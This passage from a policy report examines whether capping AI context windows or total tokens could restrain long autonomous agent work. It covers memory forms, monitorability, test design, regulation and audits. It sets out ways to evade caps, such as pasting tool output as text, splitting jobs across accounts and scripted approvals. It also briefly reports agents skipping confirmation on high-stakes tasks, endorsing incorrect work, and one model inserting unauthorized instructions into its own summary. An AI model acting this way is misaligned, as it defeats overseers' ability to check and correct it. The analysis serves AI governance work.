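whether the model has read a thousand tokens or ten million. An ordinary cache like the one in the earlier example reaches that size after 256 tokens. For such a model, "window length" says little about memory. A server could accept only 32,000 new tokens per call and still carry the tables over from one call to the next, so that text from much earlier continues to affect the output.

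Test-time training goes a step further by treating the table as a small set of weights W that the model trains while it reads. For each token, it takes a step of size η that reduces the error ½‖Wk − v‖², which gives

W ← W + η (v − Wk) kᵀ

This adds only the part of v that W does not already predict, so repeated information takes up less room. More elaborate versions replace the table with a small neural network.

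A developer could also update the main weights during use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* gives the example of a coding assistant that learns whenever a user accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. After six months, its weights differ from those the developer tested. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, describes this kind of learning as still under research, whereas memory features are already widely used.

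| Form of memory | What carries the past | Where it is in use |
|---|---|---|
| Cache compression | Merged keys and values | Released models, including DeepSeek-V4 |
| Linear attention | A fixed-size table per head | Released models, including Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, which also has ordinary attention layers |
| Reused cache after a deletion | Keys and values that reflect deleted text | Research prototypes |
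| Summaries with stored keys and values | Words plus hidden information | Research models, including MEMENTO |
| Weight updates during use | The model's own weights | Research |

A rule against all internal compression would make long documents much more expensive to process. A narrower rule could allow a server to reuse only what it could recompute from the text currently in the window. This would permit ordinary caching of repeated text but forbid reusing a cache after a deletion, carrying linear-attention tables past the cap, and updating weights from old sessions. Ordinary users would lose little at present, mainly the computation that cache reuse saves. But an inspector would need access to the provider's servers to check compliance, and the rule would not bind people who run open-weight models themselves.

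### Whether an overseer can read the memory

An overseer can read an agent's notes, but has no comparable way to read memory stored as numbers. In *Loss of Oversight*, an AISI study based partly on interviews with 25 experts, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) point out that current systems store memories and communicate in text, which helps people monitor them. They warn that vector memory or continual weight updates could undermine this. A cap that counts only tokens might speed up such a change, because it gives developers a reason to move memory into forms the cap doesn't count. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) ask developers to consider how their decisions affect the ability to monitor a model's reasoning, and capping the context window is one such decision.

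Some evidence supports the concern. The MEMENTO result shows that hidden information can improve accuracy when the window is small, and reusing the cache also saves money. But most methods developed for tight windows rely on text, including summaries, editable context files and recursive calls. Anthropic's and OpenAI's products also keep notes outside the window. Even without a cap, developers have compressed internal memory to make long contexts cheaper to run, and monitoring is getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening in AISI's tests, some faster than the institute expected. No developer has yet worked under a binding cap, so its effect on the choice between text and internal memory can only be inferred.

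Keeping notes as text doesn't guarantee useful oversight either. *Codex CLI v0.153.0* (2026) reports that the format of the history notes in OpenAI's optional mode is internal and undocumented, which makes it harder for outsiders to build tools that check them. Notes can also cause harm even when every line looks innocent. In one experiment in *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user asked an agent to skip confirmation during a routine clean-up, and the agent later acted on high-stakes tasks without checking. In another, a request for kindness led agents to endorse incorrect work. No attacker was involved, and a person reading the notes would probably have approved them. The experiments covered mostly one model family and fairly short tasks.

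*Always-On Agents* (2026) argues that stored memory therefore needs a record of where it came from, a limit on what it authorizes and a way to repair it after a bad action. In the clean-up example, the note would have to limit the permission to that clean-up, and the harness would have to enforce that limit when the agent read the note again.

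## Setting a limit and testing whether it is selective

A 32,000-token cap can cripple document research with one harness and do little harm with another, so the number alone doesn't reveal whether a limit is selective. Whoever sets a limit has to test it on the models, harnesses and kinds of work it will affect. The test has five steps:

1. State which tasks the limit should prevent and which it should protect.
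2. Choose where to place the limit, anywhere from the training sequences to the total tokens used on a task.
3. At several window sizes, measure how much of its full-window performance the model keeps on reasoning, on documents and on agent tasks. Give the agent the best compaction and storage available.
4. Call the limit selective only if agent performance falls well before the other two.
5. Repeat the test as models and methods improve.

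### Running the test

A provider might want a limit that stops agents from doing week-long software projects that nobody reviews, but still lets them write mathematical proofs, review 1,000-page case files and program under supervision. Some work belongs to both groups. An agent that reads fifty papers, runs experiments for three days and writes up the results is doing science, but it is also working alone for a long time. The provider has to decide how to classify such cases before the test, or it could later count them on whichever side makes the limit look better.

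Testers only have to change a setting to test a cap on the served window. To test a cap on trained length, they need a model trained on shorter sequences, and they should extend its window as an outsider would before they measure anything.

For each kind of work, they then calculate

share kept at window W = score with window W / score with the full window

The provider should set the passing thresholds before it sees the results. It might require a cap to preserve at least 90% of performance on reasoning and document work, and at most 50% on the agent tasks it wants to prevent. If reasoning needs a 16,000-token window to keep 90% and document work needs 60,000, the cap can be no lower than 60,000. The limit passes if agents keep at most 50% of their performance at that size. If they keep 85%, no cap on the window will pass, because a lower one would push document work below 90%.

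Small tests can miss such differences. With 90 questions, as in NVIDIA's document test, and a score near 50%, the standard error is about 5 points:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 90) = 0.053

A real loss of 5 points could easily go unnoticed. Aghajohari and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each problem in their reasoning tests, which brought the standard deviation below 0.4 points. But repeated sampling doesn't make up for a small or unusual set of problems.

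Agent tasks are the easiest tests to get wrong, because a faulty harness can lower scores and make a limit look effective. When METR compared harnesses in February 2026, it read transcripts from tasks on which Claude Code or Codex did much worse than its own harnesses. Some of the failures occurred because scoring code rejected correct answers for containing spaces or line breaks. The commercial harnesses were not clearly better than METR's. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's simple loop in 50.7% of statistical resamples, no better than chance, and with GPT-5, Codex beat METR's more elaborate harness in 14.5%. METR did not vary the context window, so testers would have to compare harnesses again at each window size.

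The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI under the EU's AI Act, contains a suitable standard for this step. It requires signatories to bring out a model's abilities in safety tests with state-of-the-art methods, including better harnesses and tools, more compute and fine-tuning. Signatories must at least match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model. An agent tested under a context cap should therefore have trained compaction, an editable context, notes and helpers, all of which researchers have already published.

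Test results can go out of date quickly. For example, revising only the summary prompt nearly doubled Kimi-K2.7-Code's success with a 4,000-token window. The code generally requires a new risk report on a company's most capable models at least every six months. Six months would also be a sensible maximum interval between tests, with an extra test whenever a better compaction method appears.

### What the existing figures show

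The table applies the formula to published results. A dash means that there is no figure.

| Work | Source | 8K | 16K | 24K to 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics | Yan and colleagues | 104% | – | – |
| Science questions | Aghajohari and colleagues | – | 100% and 101% | – |
| Questions about long documents (LongBench v2) | Belcak and colleagues | – | 99% and 103% | – |
| Research in a large document collection | Devoto and colleagues | – | – | 75%, compared with 64K |
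| Programming issues | Belcak and colleagues | – | 98% | 107% |
| Optimization tasks of up to 12 hours | Shao and colleagues | – | – | 94%, compared with 128K |
| Projects lasting days or weeks | none | – | – | – |

These results are nearly the opposite of what a selective limit would produce. At about 32K tokens, performance on document research fell by a quarter, while agents' performance fell little or even improved. Reasoning held up well, but programming did too.

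This is weak evidence about any particular cap. No model appears in every row, so differences between models and harnesses may explain part of the pattern. The document research figure is for Kimi K3 when it managed its own context, and other models gave different results. Nearly all the programming issues take a person less than four hours, so they are not the kind of work a limit is meant to prevent. The row for long projects, which matters most, is empty, and no figure covers a cap of 200,000 tokens.

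### The missing experiment

To fill the last row, an experiment would have to measure an agent's time horizon at different window sizes, with and without compaction. Measuring average success on short tasks isn't enough, because it can barely change even when success on long tasks drops a lot. If a cap halved an agent's time horizon from 40 hours to 20, success on a one-hour task would fall only from 97.6% to 95.2% on METR's curve with b = 1, but success on a 40-hour task would fall from 50% to 33%.

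In the experiment, one model would attempt the same tasks, from minutes to weeks long, with windows of 16K, 32K, 64K, 128K, 200K and 1 million tokens. At each size it would work in three ways:

- without compaction, so that a run ends when the window is full
- with ordinary summaries
- with the best available combination of trained compaction, files and helpers

The total token budget would have to be large enough that it never ended a run. If the horizon grew with the context window in the runs without compaction but stayed nearly flat in the runs with the best methods, a cap on the window would restrain only agents that lack those methods. If it grew in both, a cap could work. METR has varied the model, the harness and the total token budget in its studies, but not the window.

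Cost is one obstacle. The experiment would take 24,624 runs with 228 tasks, the number in Fithian's reanalysis, and METR's usual six attempts at each. It would use up to 197 billion tokens, at 8 million per run. A smaller version with 50 long tasks and three window sizes would need 2,700 runs. It should include work that depends on knowing a large codebase, which METR's tasks rarely require.

Testing a limit by shrinking the window takes less compute than lengthening the task. Devoto and colleagues use the term "context pressure" for the ratio of the tokens a task needs to the tokens the window holds. A task that needs 12,000 tokens has a context pressure of 3 in a 4,000-token window, the same as a 600,000-token task in a 200,000-token window. The two tests are still not equivalent, because the agent has much less room for its summary in the small window and a short task contains few old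 decisions that it could forget.

### Four designs compared

A provider doesn't have to give every user and every task the same window.

| Design | What speaks for it | How it fails | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short window for everyone | It is one number that applies to every call | Agents continue through compaction while document work suffers | Time horizons hold steady while document scores fall |
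| A long window for reading and reasoning, a short one when tools are enabled | People can still load a long file and ask about it | Customers run the tools themselves and exchange plain text with the model | Long calls return commands, and the next calls contain the results |
| A cap on total tokens per task, across all resets | It limits the whole job | It stops long reasoning too, and users split jobs | New sessions open with notes from sessions that reached the cap |
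| Long windows only for vetted users | Hospitals, law firms and laboratories keep long-context work | Users share or resell access, and vetted users run risky agents | One account handles many unrelated jobs, or incidents occur at vetted organizations |

The design with a shorter window for tool use comes closest to a selective limit, but the provider has to recognize tool use. A customer can avoid the shorter window by asking the model to write each command as ordinary text, running the command on another computer and pasting the output into the next message. To the provider, this looks like a conversation about programming. The shorter window also applies to research in large document collections, because an agent needs tools to search them.

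Vetting users helps against people who would misuse a model. It does much less about the danger that Cohen and colleagues describe, in which a capable agent has its own incentive to resist interference, because that danger doesn't depend on what the user intends. The developer's own researchers would probably be among the heaviest users of long context windows, so the company would be vetting itself unless an outside body did the vetting.

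Developers could combine any of these designs with limits on training for tool use, on the length of training episodes and on memory between sessions.

### Capping total tokens

A cap on total tokens ends a job that could otherwise continue through any number of context resets. If an agent adds s new tokens at each step, a cap of B new tokens allows at most B / s steps. At 2,500 new tokens per step, a cap of 1 million stops the agent after 400 steps, however good its summaries are.

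Such a cap also limits how long the model can spend writing. At 65 tokens a second, the speed that Tirmazi and colleagues give for Claude Fable 5, writing 1 million tokens takes a little over four hours. Waiting for a program to finish adds time but no tokens, so a provider that cares about total running time could also set a time limit. Helpers that work in parallel finish sooner, but their tokens count toward the same cap if the provider treats their work as part of the task.

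The cap should count only new text, because an agent could otherwise stretch its allowance by compacting more often.

Testing a total cap requires fewer new runs than testing a window cap, because testers can reuse runs they already have. METR plots an agent's score at different token totals by counting every run that is still unfinished at a given total as a failure. Testers can use the same graph to estimate the agent's score under a cap at each level. The estimate may be too low, because an agent that knows its allowance can plan for it. An agent with too few tokens may also submit many hurried answers just before the limit, which METR checks for. Testers should therefore confirm the chosen level with new runs in which the agent can see how many tokens it has left.

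The allowance would have to be fairly low to have any effect. Raising Claude Opus 4.5's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed its time horizon, so an allowance in that range would have hardly limited it on METR's tasks. The right level also depends on the model. GPT-5.6 Sol used about a quarter as many tokens per programming issue as Claude Opus 4.5, so the same allowance would permit much longer jobs with some models than with others.

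A low cap on total tokens also cuts off long reasoning. A cap of 100,000 would have halted Wu and colleagues' model long before it stopped improving on contest problems, but a 32,000-token context window would not have affected it. Comparing every pair of passages in a 1,000-page case file takes about 56 million tokens. Supervised work can be just as long. The engineer whose sessions Vartziotis and colleagues recorded averaged up to 1.2 million new tokens per session.

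A provider could protect supervised work by renewing the allowance each time a person reviews what the agent has done. The cap would then apply to unsupervised work, which is closer to the concern. But users could approve without reading, or write a script that approves for them.

Splitting a job across accounts is also easy. If each session ends with a 2,000-token note for the next, ten accounts with 1 million tokens each can complete a job of nearly 10 million tokens. Writing and reading the notes uses less than half a percent of the allowance. The provider could look for matching notes or shared payment details, but it cannot see sessions the user runs with a competitor.

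### The case for a limit as one layer

Alongside monitoring and access controls, a context limit could make dangerous work slower, less reliable and more expensive, which would be useful even if the limit didn't stop every long job.

Reliability is the best of these arguments. Losses from compaction add up, so they harm a plan that depends on hundreds of correct steps more than a short task. But an attacker may need to succeed only once, and better summaries reduce the effect. An unreliable agent can also be dangerous, so anyone defending the limit would have to require harnesses to keep safety instructions outside the summarized text.

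The delay from a context limit is valuable if other safeguards are on the way. A provider can shorten its context window in a day, but most measures in the SAFE AI Act, a draft US bill, would not take effect for 18 months, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The delay might be short, though, because compaction training takes little compute and the leading models can already work across context resets.

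The argument that context limits raise costs is weaker. Smaller contexts can lower the total cost, as they did for Claude Opus 5.5, even though agents take more steps after compaction. Only a cap on total tokens reliably raises the cost, because it forces users to maintain several accounts.

Frequent resets could also help oversight, because each one produces a short summary that a person or another model can check before the agent continues. This works only if the summary is honest and complete. In the OpenAI case, a model inserted unauthorized instructions into its own summary, so an overseer would also need the full record.

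### The case against a limit

The limit most directly harms science and other document work, especially where a text search can't find the evidence. A cap of 128K tokens would avoid much of this harm, but it would rarely force an agent to compact its context on ordinary programming tasks, so it would also restrain agents less.

Developers also have a commercial reason not to limit context. Epoch AI estimates that 10 million tokens would hold about six hours of computer use recorded as screenshots, and 10 billion would hold about eight months. If text and audio are enough, about 40 million tokens might hold several months of work experience. A model with that much context could learn a job as an employee does, so a developer that alone gave up long windows could lose customers to its competitors.

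However, developers may willingly accept small windows to save computation, as long as their models can still do long tasks. Aghajohari and colleagues calculate that, at a million tokens, reasoning in chunks takes one-seventeenth of the computation of an ordinary chain of thought. But a cap on the window does not restrain a model that can do long tasks in a small window.

Open-weight models are harder to limit because outsiders can run them without the provider's cap and cheaply extend a short context window. A limit on the most capable closed models could still be useful while open models are behind them, but its value would be temporary and would depend on the size of the gap.

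The limit could also create false assurance. A regulator who knows that a model has a 32,000-token window may assume that it can't do long autonomous work, and may then require less monitoring. Any report of the window's size should therefore include the time horizon measured under the limit with the best available harness. Until someone has measured that time horizon, safety assessors should not assume that the limit reduces risk.

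### What laws and codes require

The EU's AI Act mentions context length only as something to disclose, and sets no maximum. The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists what a provider of a general-purpose model must tell companies that build on it, including the maximum size of inputs and outputs, with "context window length" as an example. The *Model Documentation Form* that accompanies the EU's code of practice also sets no maximum, but has providers report the maximum input size for each type of input, such as text or images.

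The code's safety chapter comes closer to addressing how long agents run. It lists long-horizon planning, autonomous operation, and access to tools and computing power among possible sources of serious risk, but gives no number for any of them. Signatories must update their risk report if a change in the model's abilities or use undermines their reasons for accepting the risk. The code's examples of such changes include additional tools and more computation during use. A company whose report relied on a context cap would therefore probably have to complete a new assessment before raising the cap.

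Signatories also write their own safety frameworks, which set out the levels of risk they will accept. A company could include a cap on context or total tokens in its framework. In its tests, the company would then have to assess whether the cap works as planned, whether anyone has circumvented it and how likely it is to become less effective. These questions closely match the last three steps of the procedure above.

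The AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission says the rules for AI systems and general-purpose models also cover agents, and that a model's autonomy or use of tools can decide whether it counts as posing systemic risk. The Commission calls its thinking on regulating agents preliminary.

In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of three federal bills under discussion. It would let CAISI, the federal government's AI testing centre, set bounds on how fast capabilities grow or "on inputs to the development of frontier models". Bounds on inputs could plausibly cover the length of training sequences or episodes. They less clearly cover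 the context window a company offers to customers, which isn't an input to development. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight, which might restrict long unsupervised runs more directly than a context cap would.

### Checking compliance from outside

Anyone with an account can check a cap on the context window that a server provides. The tester writes a text slightly longer than the cap, with a random code at the start and a question asking for that code at the end. The server should reject the request. If it shortens the text instead, the model should be unable to give the code. To look for memory carried between calls, the tester can give a code in one session and ask for it in another. This would reveal stored facts, but it could miss subtler traces in a reused cache.

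An ordinary account doesn't show what the company offers its own staff or its largest customers, so checking that requires access to the servers' settings and logs. Total-token caps are even harder to check from outside, because each customer sees only their own use. An auditor inside the company could compare token logs with bills, since customers pay by the token, and with the servers' computing time. For a limit on trained length, the auditor would need the training records, because outside tests show only how well the model uses long text.

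Outside evaluators may soon have some of this access. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies, while the other two federal bills rely on independent verification organizations. The EU code already requires outside evaluators in most cases. It also bars companies from storing or analysing the evaluators' test runs without permission, which makes it harder to tailor a model's behaviour to the test. But none of these auditors would check a context limit unless a law or the company's own framework set one.
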